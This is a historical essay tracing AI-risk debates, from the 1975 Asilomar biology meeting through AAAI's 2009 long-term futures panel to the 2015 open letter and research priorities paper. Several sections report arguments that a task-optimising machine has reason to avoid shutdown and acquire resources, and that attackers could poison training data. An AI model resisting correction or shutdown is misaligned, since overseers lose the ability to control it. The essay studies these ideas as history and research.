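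Baltimore told the opening session at Asilomar that recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", and that the meeting would not discuss that use. The plasmid working group had wanted the final declaration to call for an international treaty against altering microbes for military purposes, but the organisers left this out. When participants asked why, Baltimore said that opinion had split over whether the question was practical or a philosophical one about the right of free inquiry. Berg found a compromise, stating that some experiments should not be done at all with the containment then available. Cobb, who tells this story, observes that the wording left open whether they might be permissible later.

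The omission looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to use recombinant DNA in weapons. Cobb regrets the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had helped bring about President Nixon's decision to give up American biological weapons. It is hard to see how Meselson or anybody else at Asilomar could have stopped a secret Soviet programme, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month later, banned new weapons of this sort anyway. But the omission does show the limits of the Asilomar approach, since air locks and weakened bacteria protect against accidents but not against somebody who means to release the organism.

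The meeting spent as little time on ethics as on weapons. The students in Sicily had wanted to talk about genetic engineering of human beings, and to judge by the newspapers, so had much of the public. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debates in Germany and the United States, traces the public's alarm to visions of redesigned people that had circulated since the 1960s and had little to do with what the researchers were doing. Critics complain that the scientists turned a moral and political question into a technical one and then kept control of it. In an open letter to the meeting, Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants did not formally discuss the letter, and Brenner said later that most people had read it and thrown it away. Berg had invited one of the signatories, the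 Harvard geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, but he did not come. Another signatory, Jonathan King, thought that having one left-winger among 150 people would have been "a set-up".

A further charge, that the scientists were protecting themselves from legislation, fits the Asilomar meeting better than the moratorium. In July 1974 Berg's committee asked a government agency to oversee the work, well before Congress took an interest, which makes it less likely that the committee was trying to keep the government out. But that November Baltimore told an audience at MIT, "We're stuck between self-interest of scientists and the public interest", and Leber reports that he and his colleagues feared overly strict state regulation. The effect of the lawyers' evening at Asilomar also suggests that the scientists were concerned about legislation. The evidence suggests that they were worried about both an epidemic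 and Congress.

Commercial motives are harder to assess. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Yi reports that Berg knew about the application. The university said a patent would help it control safety, but Yi finds little support for this in what happened next. Cohen was also one of the few people to vote against the Asilomar agreement, which would be odd if the patent was meant to shape it.

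Fredrickson defends the participants by arguing that they should be judged only on what anyone could have known in 1975. That standard excludes both the critics' point that none of the feared hazards appeared and the admirers' point that many medicines followed. Even Krimsky, who thought the organisers should have included experts on infectious disease, environmental groups and people concerned with workers' health, admitted that opening up the process risked losing control of the issues. The narrow agenda and hand-picked audience probably made agreement possible in three and a half days, but they also meant that the arguments left out of the meeting resurfaced a year later in places like Cambridge.

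The anniversary in 2025 brought praise, criticism and a conference on newer problems in the field, The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall called the original meeting a "remarkable success story" but accepted that its participants had greatly overstated the dangers. Both judgments can be true. If the precautions had prevented a disaster, trouble should have followed when the NIH moved most of the work into ordinary laboratories in 1980. None did, so most of the experiments were probably safe all along. But nobody could have known that in 1974, and starting to find out was well worth a seven-month delay.

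Cobb stresses that most molecular biologists took no part in the debate. Francis Crick, Watson's partner in the discovery of DNA's structure, said nothing during the argument in Sicily and declined for years afterwards to write about the subject, although he shared an office with Brenner. He privately told a friend that he would be reluctant to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*.

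## AAAI's panel on long-term AI futures, 2008 and 2009

In 2008 AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. No experiment like Mertz's prompted AAAI to look into catastrophic risk. Horvitz apparently acted because so many people were talking about the subject. The terms of reference on AAAI's website cite worries among both scientists and the public. They mention Good's intelligence explosion, films about machines that escape control, and the "singularity", Vinge's name for the upheaval he expected once machines could outthink people.

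The panel's members were to consider the "nature and timing" of AI's successes, including machines that might match or surpass human intelligence, and to respond to fears about loss of control. They were also to consider whether researchers needed guidelines and whether autonomous systems needed policies to constrain their behaviour. The panel was therefore free to recommend guidelines, as Berg's committee had done in 1974 when it asked the NIH for them.

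### The members and their meeting

The panel had 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. Nearly all were established computer scientists, such as Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun of Stanford and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon. The clearest exception was Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist. Tambe and Etzioni had both worked on Asimov's first law.

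Nobody from the machine ethics community took part, as Wallach and Allen (2009) pointed out in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They had an interest in the matter, having just written a book about machines that make moral decisions. The panel also had no member from the institutes that took claims of catastrophic risk most seriously, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2013, however, Anders Sandberg of the Oxford institute joined Thrun and a former AAAI president on a panel called "What If We Succeed?" at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main gatherings. *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013), a speaker's account, describes the discussion as "intense but cordial".

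The members of the 2008 panel talked by email and telephone for several months, then met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009. A photograph of the attendees shows 19 of the 25, but not Etzioni, who had helped issue the call for safe agents in 1994.

They worked in three subgroups, all of which changed their names along the way.

| Chair | Name on AAAI's website | Name in the interim report | Main subjects |
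|---|---|---|---|
| David McAllester | Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines | Pace, Concerns, Control | Intelligence explosion, loss of control |
| Milind Tambe | Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing | Shorter-Term Challenges | Privacy, cooperation between people and machines, malicious use |
| David Waltz | Ethical and Legal Challenges | Ethical and Legal Issues | Liability, weapons, machines that imitate emotion |

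The interim report contains no guidelines for researchers and no dates for any advance, even though both subjects had been in the terms of reference. These omissions are consistent with the removal of "Guidelines" and "Nature and Timing."

### The scepticism and the advice to reassure

Horvitz and Selman published the panel's interim report in August 2009, in their names as chairs. It is a few pages long, and there is no indication that AAAI's executive council adopted it. It is therefore their summary of what the panellists thought, not an official AAAI position.

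They described fears about AI's long-term outcomes as concerns of "lay people" that science fiction had popularised for decades. They wrote that the public, novelists and futurists tend to dwell on radical outcomes and overlook the ordinary opportunities and problems of putting AI to use. Their example of a utopian was Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who wrote *The Singularity Is Near*. For the catastrophic view, they cited novels and films about robots running out of control and named no scientist. This was misleading about where the idea came from, because Wiener and Good were not lay people. The panel's own terms of reference had introduced Good as a statistician.

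The chairs then reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. It would have helped to assess these separately, because thinking an explosion unlikely addresses Good's argument but not Wiener's concern about losing control. People can lose control of a machine that never improves itself, as the owner of Wiener's bottle factory does. An intelligence explosion could also, in principle, happen with people firmly in charge, as Good hoped.

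McAllester's subgroup suggested telling people and organisations outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". Researchers would give the reasons for their "overall comfort", explain how AI could improve people's lives, and direct attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

### The research the panel wanted

Despite the scepticism, the panellists agreed that it would be worth studying how to understand and verify the range of behaviour of complex computer systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Verification means proving that a program cannot break a given rule, rather than running it many times to see whether it does. A proof can cover every combination of a program's settings at once, while testing each one soon becomes impractical as the number of settings grows. A program with just 50 on-off settings has about 1.1 quadrillion combinations, and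 checking a million a second would take 36 years.

A proof holds only for the world it describes. Weld and Etzioni's planner had needed a world that changed only through the planner's own actions. Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist who sat on the panel, later drew the same contrast in slides for a 2015 talk, calling it much harder to guarantee the behaviour of an autonomous system in the open world than that of a closed system (Grosz, 2015, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*).

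The panel reviewed methods from a fairly respectable branch of computer science that one might regard as formal, modern versions of Asimov's laws. In *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) wrote that progress on these methods would bear on worries about losing control of intelligent machines. The interim report doesn't make this connection as plainly.

Some panellists also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish classes of accelerating intelligence. The chairs gave no examples, but the classes matter because they affect how far a machine's ability can rise. Ability levels off if each redesign adds half as much as the one before, but keeps rising if each adds the same amount or more.

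The time between redesigns matters too. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into two years, and even equal gains would add up to an explosion. Physical limits would stop any real machine well short of that. Still, two researchers could disagree completely about Good's argument just because they assumed different returns or different timetables.

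According to Horvitz and Selman, technical work of this kind would help people understand how likely such events were and what risks they carried. That fits awkwardly with the subgroup's advice to tell the public that the events were unlikely. People can reasonably doubt an idea that nobody has defined well, but saying that the idea is doubtful and needs more work is a weaker message than the one the subgroup proposed.

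### Malicious use and shorter-term problems

The panel was more worried about deliberate misuse of AI by individuals, organisations and hostile governments. Future computer viruses and worms might learn and reason, draw on a growing range of information about their victims, and study a person or an organisation for a long time before secretly causing harm. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attempts, but they reported a shared sense that researchers should start work on defences, in fields such as cryptography and intrusion detection, before any evidence of these crimes appeared.

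Horvitz returned to the idea in 2014 under the name "criminal AI". He imagined malware that would work across a victim's devices and run experiments to improve its skills before attacking.

The panel recommended work on malicious use even though no case was known, but it recommended reassurance about loss of control. Giving malicious use priority was justified because malware already existed in 2009, as did people who wanted to make it worse, and the panel only had to imagine those people with better tools. Superintelligence required several steps that nobody knew how to take. But these differences do little to show that the risk of losing control was small.

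Waltz's subgroup also discussed autonomous systems that might one day choose targets for weapons, or advise people who did. By contrast, the organisers of the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, where the AI researchers later met too, had kept biological weapons off the agenda.

Much of the remaining discussion was about ordinary failures of control. Panellists wanted machines that could explain their reasoning and uncertainty, and pass tasks to and from people more smoothly. Horvitz later gave China Airlines flight 006 as an example of a bad handover. In 1985 the Boeing 747's autopilot compensated for a failed engine until it no longer could, and the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. Waltz's subgroup asked who would be liable when an autonomous system did something costly that nobody had foreseen. It also saw value in bringing in ethicists, psychologists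 and legal scholars, so their near-absence from the panel looks like a missed opportunity.

### The panel's comparison of itself with 1975

Horvitz and Selman said they chose Asilomar mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", and partly for its symbolism. They shared the biologists' aim of social responsibility and hoped to write something as crisp and digestible as the recombinant DNA report, for both scientists and the public.

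Horvitz and Selman added that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had needed to deal urgently with a new ability to alter genetic material, and had met during a moratorium. AI, by contrast, had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its own researchers found the pace somewhat disappointing. Horvitz and Selman still considered the study timely because more AI systems were in real use, people relied on automation more, and developers outside the research community were getting access to sophisticated methods through ready-made toolkits. Some panellists also saw urgency, but among non-experts, who had Kurzweil's book and would soon have a film of the same name.

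The contrast is largely fair. By the summer of 1973, biologists could join almost any two pieces of DNA, so their colleagues could already do some of the experiments they feared. They could describe those experiments and ask people not to start them. AI researchers in 2009 could not build a superintelligence or identify the experiment that would produce one, so they had no specific work to put under a moratorium.

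It is less helpful on the size of the risk. Berg and his colleagues had admitted that their hazards were potential rather than demonstrated, so the lack of demonstrated harm was common to both fields. The slow pace of AI was a reason to think that there was time, but the panel was inconsistent about whether to use it, calling for research while offering reassurance that weakened the case for doing it.

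The panel also produced no agreement comparable to the 1975 statement. Biologists had left Asilomar with terms that became interim rules the next day. The AI panel's interim report came out six months after its meeting and recommended several kinds of research, but didn't specify who should pay for them.

### The missing rationale

Scientists could not share the rationale for their comfort unless someone wrote it down. Horvitz and Selman said the panel had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but they did not explain where it had found the argument weak. They gave no probabilities and did not say how many panellists held each view. The nearest thing to evidence is the remark about AI's disappointing pace, but it appears in the comparison with 1975, not in the discussion of the intelligence explosion.

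Slow progress was decent evidence that nothing dramatic would happen in 2010, but much weaker evidence about 2030, especially since the disappointment came from comparing progress with researchers' own earlier hopes. Researchers who had repeatedly overestimated their speed might also underestimate it. McAllester made a similar point on his blog, which the Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) quotes. John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, had told him that human-level AI would arrive in "between five and five hundred years". McAllester concluded that, with so much uncertainty, it was prudent to think about making such machines friendly.

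McAllester chaired the subgroup on control. In July 2009, shortly before the interim report appeared, Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who knew several of the panellists, reported a conversation with him in a blog post, *The Singularity* (Fortnow, 2009). McAllester expected computers first to become easy to talk to, and then to undergo an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer builds a better version of itself, which then does the same. He would not commit to a date, but said that machines could outthink people within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. Elsewhere he called this an "incredibly dangerous scenario", though he thought the early stages of AGI would be safe and would give researchers something to practise on.

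"Overall" scepticism was compatible with one dissenter, even an important one, but Grosz's slides suggest that the disagreement was wider. Her findings included differences of opinion within AI about loss of control and about utopian and dystopian futures, as well as the possibility that a technical surprise such as deep learning might cause a jump in capabilities. The interim report does not mention deep learning, and Grosz was writing six years later, when everybody in the field knew about it, so the example may have been hers and not the panel's. Even so, her account and McAllester's remarks make it hard to believe that AI scientists shared one comfortable view and only had to explain it to everyone else.

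Fortnow himself doubted the singularity because he believed that people think in ways computers never can. If true, this would settle the matter, but he offered no argument for it, and a reader compared him to nineteenth-century chemists who thought nobody could ever make organic compounds in a laboratory. Another reader tried a more rigorous argument that no machine can build one more intelligent than itself. If machine A can build machine B, then A can also simulate B step by step, and so can compute anything that B can. But the reader added that the simulation may be far too slow to be useful. A machine that does in an hour what takes its maker a century has an enormous advantage even if the maker could do the same work in principle, and speed was what had worried Wiener about the off switch.

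The panel may well have heard better arguments at Asilomar, but neither the final report nor the rationale seems ever to have appeared. According to the interim report, the final report "has not yet been issued", and the version of AAAI's text in the book *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012) has the same sentence. In 2026, AAAI's page on the panel still offered only the chairs' report and a set of slides.

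### How people received it

The panel first presented its work to colleagues at IJCAI-09 in Pasadena, California. IJCAI's programme entry, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists a one-hour session on the afternoon of 15 July, with Horvitz and Selman as moderators and six other panel members as speakers. The speakers included Tambe and Waltz, who had chaired two of the subgroups, but not McAllester, who may simply have had a scheduling conflict.

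The wider public heard about the panel ten days later. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, a web page about the study, lists a *New York Times* article of 25 July headed "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man" and a *New Scientist* article of 27 July about the worst that could happen. Fortnow, who saw the *Times* story on Sunday's front page, thought it read a bit like bad science fiction. The headline was nearly the opposite of what the chairs would report in August, that most of these scientists did not worry much about being outsmarted. Horvitz's call in the newspaper for computer scientists to respond had contributed to the more urgent impression.

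Critics of the interim report focused on its reassurances. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, grouped the panel with Kurzweil and the technologist Jaron Lanier as people trying to calm the public. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, Hibbard (2010) argued that human minds have a physical basis, that technology can eventually do whatever is physically possible, and that machines far more intelligent than people would therefore probably exist within the lifetimes of children already born. He accepted that people might keep control of these machines, but he worried about which people would, since the owners could use them to replace workers, invade privacy or prop up dictators with robot armies. Hibbard was a little unfair to the panel, which had discussed privacy and hostile governments. But he was right that human control offers little reassurance to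 people who have no part in it.

*Singularity Hypotheses* printed two replies after the interim report. In one, Itamar Arel, a machine learning researcher, thought the report reflected researchers' frustration at still waiting for a breakthrough. He thought one might come before long, perhaps with help from neuroscience, and considered deep learning a promising line of work. He wanted researchers to assume for the sake of argument that human-level machines were possible, then ask how long people would have before they could no longer control them. He warned that simply dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

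The other reply came from Vinge, and it was surprisingly friendly given that the panel had doubted his idea of a singularity. He especially agreed with the panel about improving cooperation between people and machines. He considered this and continued discussion the most important ways to ensure a good outcome. He saw no need for anyone to "cry in the wilderness", because he expected more and more people to join in, mostly for happy reasons.

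### Whether the panel dismissed the risk

The panel can sound dismissive. It treated the catastrophic claim as a worry held by uninformed people, concluded that it was probably wrong, and proposed to tell people so without publishing an argument. Selman later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that members found the outside warnings too alarmist. Readers would think poorly of a biologist who had answered Pollack's telephone call this way.

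But AAAI took the subject seriously enough to ask 25 prominent researchers to spend months on it. Neither Samuel's 1960 article nor AAAI's 1994 conference had involved anything comparable. The panel appears to have been the first organised attempt by any of the three societies to assess the catastrophic claim itself, and it recommended research that people worried about loss of control would also have wanted. The common account of dismissal until 2015 is wrong about AAAI's willingness to examine the claim, though it is closer to the truth about what most of the panellists concluded.

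The better criticism of the panel is that it had little follow-up. Open Philanthropy (2014), a grant-making organisation, published notes of a conversation in which panel member Tom Dietterich said that AI researchers accepted safety as a legitimate subject, but that funding agencies cared more about improving what AI could do. The panel had no money to change that. Horvitz took his plans for a longer study to Stanford University in 2014 rather than back to AAAI. Grosz listed a "clear value in repeating this exercise" among the panel's findings, but the next presidential panel on AAAI's website dates from 2025.

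## How AAAI's leaders changed their position around 2015

The main follow-up to AAAI's 2008 panel took place outside AAAI. Early in 2014 Horvitz asked Stanford University to host a hundred-year programme to study AI's effects on people and society, and Stanford agreed that June. Horvitz and his wife, Mary, paid for it. A standing committee would recruit a new study panel every five years, and each panel would spend about a year on a public report. Horvitz traced the idea to the AAAI panel, which had raised more questions than one panel could settle.

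Horvitz's founding memo for the One Hundred Year Study lists 18 topics, including "loss of control of AI systems". He asked whether a dangerous superintelligence was possible, how it might arise and what research would help to prevent it. But he expected that the harm from delays in putting useful AI to work would continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced. He also wrote that anxieties about losing control "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and wondered whether those anxieties might slow or stop important research.

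That summer Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence*, which argued that machines far more capable than people could cause a catastrophe unless someone first worked out how to control them. Etopia News (2015), a small news blog, partly credited the book for a surge of public warnings from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. The book cannot have prompted Horvitz's proposal, which came before it.

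### The Puerto Rico meeting and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute held a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others had started the non-profit in 2014. According to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), Tallinn paid for the whole meeting and 79 people took part. AAAI did not sponsor it, but both chairs of AAAI's 2008 panel, Horvitz and Selman, sat on the 11-member organising committee, along with the founders of the AI company DeepMind. The programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) also lists Tom Dietterich, by then AAAI's president, as a panellist on law and ethics.

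The 2008 panel had included nobody from the institutes that took claims of catastrophic risk most seriously. In San Juan, Selman shared a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" with Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk. Vinge also attended, as did Hibbard, who had attacked the panel's calming tone. The organisers kept journalists out and barred participants from quoting one another without permission.

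An open letter came out of the meeting. It had just over 70 signatures when the Cambridge research centre CSER announced it on 11 January in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and about 8,600 by the end of the year. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, was listed first, followed by Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman.

The letter is mild and does not mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of control. Its signatories recommended research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Wiener would have agreed with that aim, but so would people who saw no risk of catastrophe, so a signature is poor evidence that the signatory feared one. Etzioni signed, then used a poll of AAAI fellows the next year to argue that few experts saw a threat to humanity. Russell disputed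 that conclusion in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

AAAI's *AI Magazine* printed the letter in its winter 2015 issue as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It appeared under "Letters to the Editor", with a note that the signatories included many AAAI Fellows. Dietterich had signed as "President of AAAI", which identified him without committing the association to anything.

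### The research priorities paper

The claim about catastrophic risk appeared in a longer paper in the same issue. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark reposted that paper online in 2016 under the same title as the letter. About half of it concerns near-term matters such as jobs, liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons and making software work as intended.

The paper explains why a mathematical proof of safety may not be enough. Such a proof shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. It doesn't guarantee safety if φ is false in the real world or if ψ is the wrong requirement. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to collect as much dirt as possible can empty its container on the floor and collect the same dirt again. Nobody can prove that ψ captures what people want, because nobody has written that down in a form that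 a proof could use.

In the section on long-term priorities, Russell and colleagues argued that few researchers would confidently call the chance of human-level machines negligible. They recalled that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. They compared modest spending on safety research to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire.

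Wiener had warned that an operator might not know in time that a machine needs stopping. Russell and colleagues added that a machine choosing the best actions for completing a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then complete the task. It has a similar reason to acquire information and resources, which help with almost any task. A machine can have these reasons without the will that Samuel denied to machines. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it does not resist shutdown or correction, and the paper recommends work on how to build one.

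A system that rewrites itself is also hard to verify. A result by the logician Kurt Gödel implies that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own consistency. A program that relies on such proofs therefore has trouble proving in the obvious way that an equally powerful successor will reason correctly.

Russell and colleagues presented their agenda as a natural continuation of AAAI's 2008 panel, and quoted Horvitz and Selman's interim report in support. They included the panel's call for more research and its scepticism about an intelligence explosion, but left out the rest of the sentence about scepticism, which also covered a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control. They also omitted Horvitz and Selman's advice to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. These omissions make the panel look more like a forerunner of the 2015 agenda than it was.

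### Musk's money

Days after the letter came out, Musk pledged $10 million for research. The grant announcement, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), quotes him giving the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Nearly 300 applicants asked for about $105 million, and in July the institute chose 37 teams to share about $7 million. Musk's contribution to this round was capped at $6 million. Open Philanthropy, which added $1,186,000, described these as the first grant opportunities explicitly aimed at mainstream academic work on the subject.

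Several of AAAI's leading members won grants. Dietterich and Manuela Veloso, a former AAAI president, were each to receive $200,000. Rossi, IJCAI's president and co-chair of an AAAI committee on AI's impact and ethics, was to receive $275,000. Selman's share was $24,950. Weld, who had called for safe agents in 1994, received $200,000 to study ethics for planners that use probabilities, which meant dropping the 1994 planner's assumption that every action has a predictable result. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a research centre.

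Open Philanthropy noticed that deep learning was somewhat under-represented, which was unfortunate because much of the recent excitement was about it. Open Philanthropy suggested that modest budgets and long application forms might have put off some strong applicants.

Dietterich told Etopia News that "we welcome the grants", because promoting responsible uses of AI was one of AAAI's purposes. By "we" he meant the association, so this is probably the closest AAAI came to an official position in 2015. But it was a president's reply to a blogger, and nothing suggests that the executive council voted on the statement.

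He also complained about the press. He argued that intelligence is not a single quantity, so machines will not simply pass the human level one day. Ordinary bugs already cause losses of control, he added, and people can usually fix these by pressing Control-C or restarting the computer. But he noted that engineers who make computers more secure against cyberattacks may also make a faulty program harder to stop.

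### What Dietterich and Horvitz wrote

On 26 January 2015, during AAAI's annual conference in Texas, the Computing Community Consortium, an American body that promotes computing research, published the opening of *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* by Dietterich and Horvitz (2015). They signed it as AAAI's president and former president. A post on the forum LessWrong, now titled *(misleading title removed)*, reproduces long passages from this first version, in which they placed AI doomsday scenarios "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact".

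That sentence is missing from the revised version, which Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, published that October in *Communications of the ACM*, the ACM's main magazine. It ran as a "Viewpoint", so it was the opinion of two people and not an official position of AAAI or the ACM. They had expanded their list of important risks from three to five:

1. **Bugs.** Programming errors have already killed people, and AI makes them harder to rule out because nobody can easily guarantee how a system that learns will behave, especially in a situation its designers did not foresee. Dietterich and Horvitz suggested adding a second layer of software that watches the first and steps in or raises an alarm.
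2. **Cyberattacks.** Besides stealing data, attackers could tamper with the examples from which a system learns or with its stored preferences, and so change its behaviour.
3. **The "Sorcerer's Apprentice".** A driverless car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 miles an hour. The system should work out what people mean, and ask when it is unsure.
4. **Shared autonomy.** A pilot who takes over from an autopilot without having watched closely may not understand the situation and may make it worse.
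5. **Socioeconomic effects.** Automation may be partly responsible for the growing gap between economic output per person and the typical wage.

Dietterich and Horvitz urged computer scientists to concentrate on these near-term risks, but they partly linked them to the catastrophic claim. They described many stories of runaway superintelligence as variations on the Sorcerer's Apprentice, which was "not a new problem". This treats the problem Wiener illustrated with the monkey's paw as an ordinary engineering task. The LessWrong poster objected that they had not considered whether superintelligence would make the problem different in kind. The objection has some force, because the research priorities paper, on which both men had commented, gives a reason why a more capable system might try to prevent people from correcting it, which a car that misunderstands its passenger will not do.

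### The objection from complexity theory

The 2009 interim report gave no argument for doubting an intelligence explosion, but Dietterich and Horvitz now gave one in a single sentence. They wrote that such a process runs counter to current understanding of the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. Computational complexity refers to how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

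Dietterich (2015) set out the argument more fully in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*. Most interesting reasoning problems, such as finding the best strategy in a game or working out the structure of a molecule, are *NP-hard*. As far as anybody knows, the time needed to solve them grows exponentially with their size. Suppose a problem with *n* yes-or-no choices takes 2ⁿ steps. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about 10 more choices in the same time, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and a computer a million times faster only about 20 more. If all of intelligence worked like this, each generation of machines would need an enormous gain in speed for a small gain in ability.

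Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, made a similar argument in response to the January press coverage. *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* (Polhemus, 2015) reports that he considered whether runaway intelligence was plausible given such hard problems and Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip. In the example above, each doubling of computing power allows for just one more choice.

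Good had offered no evidence about returns, and complexity theory gives a reason to expect them to shrink. But it does not show that they run out near the human level. People face the same limits and still do science by finding approximations and shortcuts. A machine could be much better than people at finding these without violating any theorem in the field. Dietterich accepted much of this argument. He wrote that progress on hard problems comes from finding structure that simplifies them, and that few computer scientists would claim to have found all the shortcuts. In the October article, he and Horvitz conceded that nobody had done formal work on the question and that machines redesigning themselves might still make "significant jumps in competencies".

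In his essay, Dietterich divided an intelligence explosion into four steps. A system has to run experiments on the world, discover new shortcuts, use them to design better computers and algorithms, and give these creations the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. He thought only the last step was dangerous, and he could not rule out that enough repetitions would produce an explosion. He considered regulating research on machine-designed computers and algorithms but thought the rules would be hard to enforce. He preferred to limit the resources that new systems receive, which he called easy because engineers do it whenever they test something. But after a test, somebody usually wants to put the system to work, and a company whose competitors give their machines more freedom may not wait until it understands its own.

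### The 2009 and 2015 positions compared

| Subject | AAAI interim report, August 2009 | Dietterich and Horvitz, October 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is worried | Lay people, novelists and futurists | Prominent people, mostly from outside computer science; they cite Bostrom and Good |
| Progress in AI | Graceful, but somewhat disappointing | Slow but steady, with surprisingly little towards general intelligence |
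| Intelligence explosion | Overall scepticism, with no argument given | Contrary to current complexity theory, though large jumps are possible |
| Loss of control | Overall scepticism about large-scale loss | Risks "very small and far in the future" |
| Research | Verification, and better definitions of an intelligence explosion | Verification and monitoring, and deeper study of superintelligence and even temporary losses of control |
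| The public | Tell people why radical outcomes are unlikely | Keep an open, two-way channel |

The estimate of the risk hardly changed. "Very small and far in the future" fairly describes what most of the 2008 panel seems to have thought. Dietterich and Horvitz still described the worry as coming mainly from outside the field, although Russell, whose signature was directly above theirs on the open letter, was an AI researcher who shared it.

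The recommendations changed more. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that computer scientists "must continue to investigate" loss of control even if they thought it unlikely, and they dropped the plan to spread reassurance. They also separated loss of control from the intelligence explosion, which the 2009 report had not done. They wrote that a system with access to weapons, financial markets or equipment for making biologically active molecules "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". If study revealed a significant risk, they added, researchers would have to develop and adopt safety practices to reduce it.

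They did not say how large a risk would count as significant, or who would decide. The threshold matters because a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone on Earth means an expected eight million deaths, which few people would call very small, while a one-in-a-billion chance means about eight.

### Selman's explanation and its rivals

Selman told the Puerto Rico meeting that a "good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds in the five years since the panel. His main reason was that machines were at last beginning to see and hear. For half a century, researchers had assumed that something else would "somehow" supply their reasoning, search and planning programs with a description of the world. Selman said that even Stanley, the driverless car Thrun's team built in 2005, drove around "blind". Once programs could recognise what was in front of them, they could use decades of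 existing methods. He mentioned robots that learned from video to recognise what a person was doing, anticipated the person's next move and planned hundreds of actions to help.

Selman thought the success of deep learning supported the roboticist Hans Moravec's idea that inadequate hardware had been the main obstacle to AI. The core ideas of deep learning were from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Many researchers had given up on them, and the field's researchers had not predicted their return. This undermines the 2009 report's reliance on AI's slow pace, since the disappointing years were apparently a poor guide to what would happen once the hardware was good enough. Selman also pointed to unprecedented commercial investment in the field. He still had doubts about whether machines could acquire common sense, which lets a person who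 is told that a large ball crashed through a table because "it" was made of Styrofoam know at once that "it" is the table.

Selman's account is specific, and he had co-chaired the panel whose mood he described. But he offered no survey to support his estimate of a "good fraction", and he agreed that AI researchers, unlike the biologists of 1975, had no consensus about what to do. His explanation also doesn't fit Horvitz, his former co-chair, very well. Nine months later, Horvitz and Dietterich listed speech recognition and computer vision among AI's achievements but still called progress slow, so even if machine perception had changed their minds, it had not changed their view of the pace.

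Outsiders clearly had influence. Tallinn paid for the meeting and Musk for most of the grants, and Dietterich and Horvitz opened their article with the "luminaries" who had spoken about a threat to humanity. But the 2008 panel had also been responding to outsiders, and it had tried to calm people down. That was harder to do by 2015, because some of the people giving the warning were harder to treat as outsiders, including Russell, whose textbook was used to teach AI students. He told the Puerto Rico meeting that few AI researchers thought superintelligence was imminent, but that breakthroughs are hard to predict and a real possibility in the medium term deserved attention now.

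Money is a weaker explanation for the change in opinion because it came too late. Horvitz had proposed his study to Stanford about a year before Musk's pledge, and Musk gave because the researchers had already signed. Dietterich did win his grant between the two versions of his article, which could raise suspicion about the missing science-fiction sentence, but he was still expressing doubts that donors were unlikely to welcome. In March, Stauth (2015), in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*, reported that he welcomed Musk's money and the "long-overdue attention" but still considered machines that try to exterminate people more science fiction than fact. The grants probably had more effect on what people worked on. Dietterich had complained in 2014 that funding agencies cared more about making AI more capable, and the grants paid for other kinds of research.

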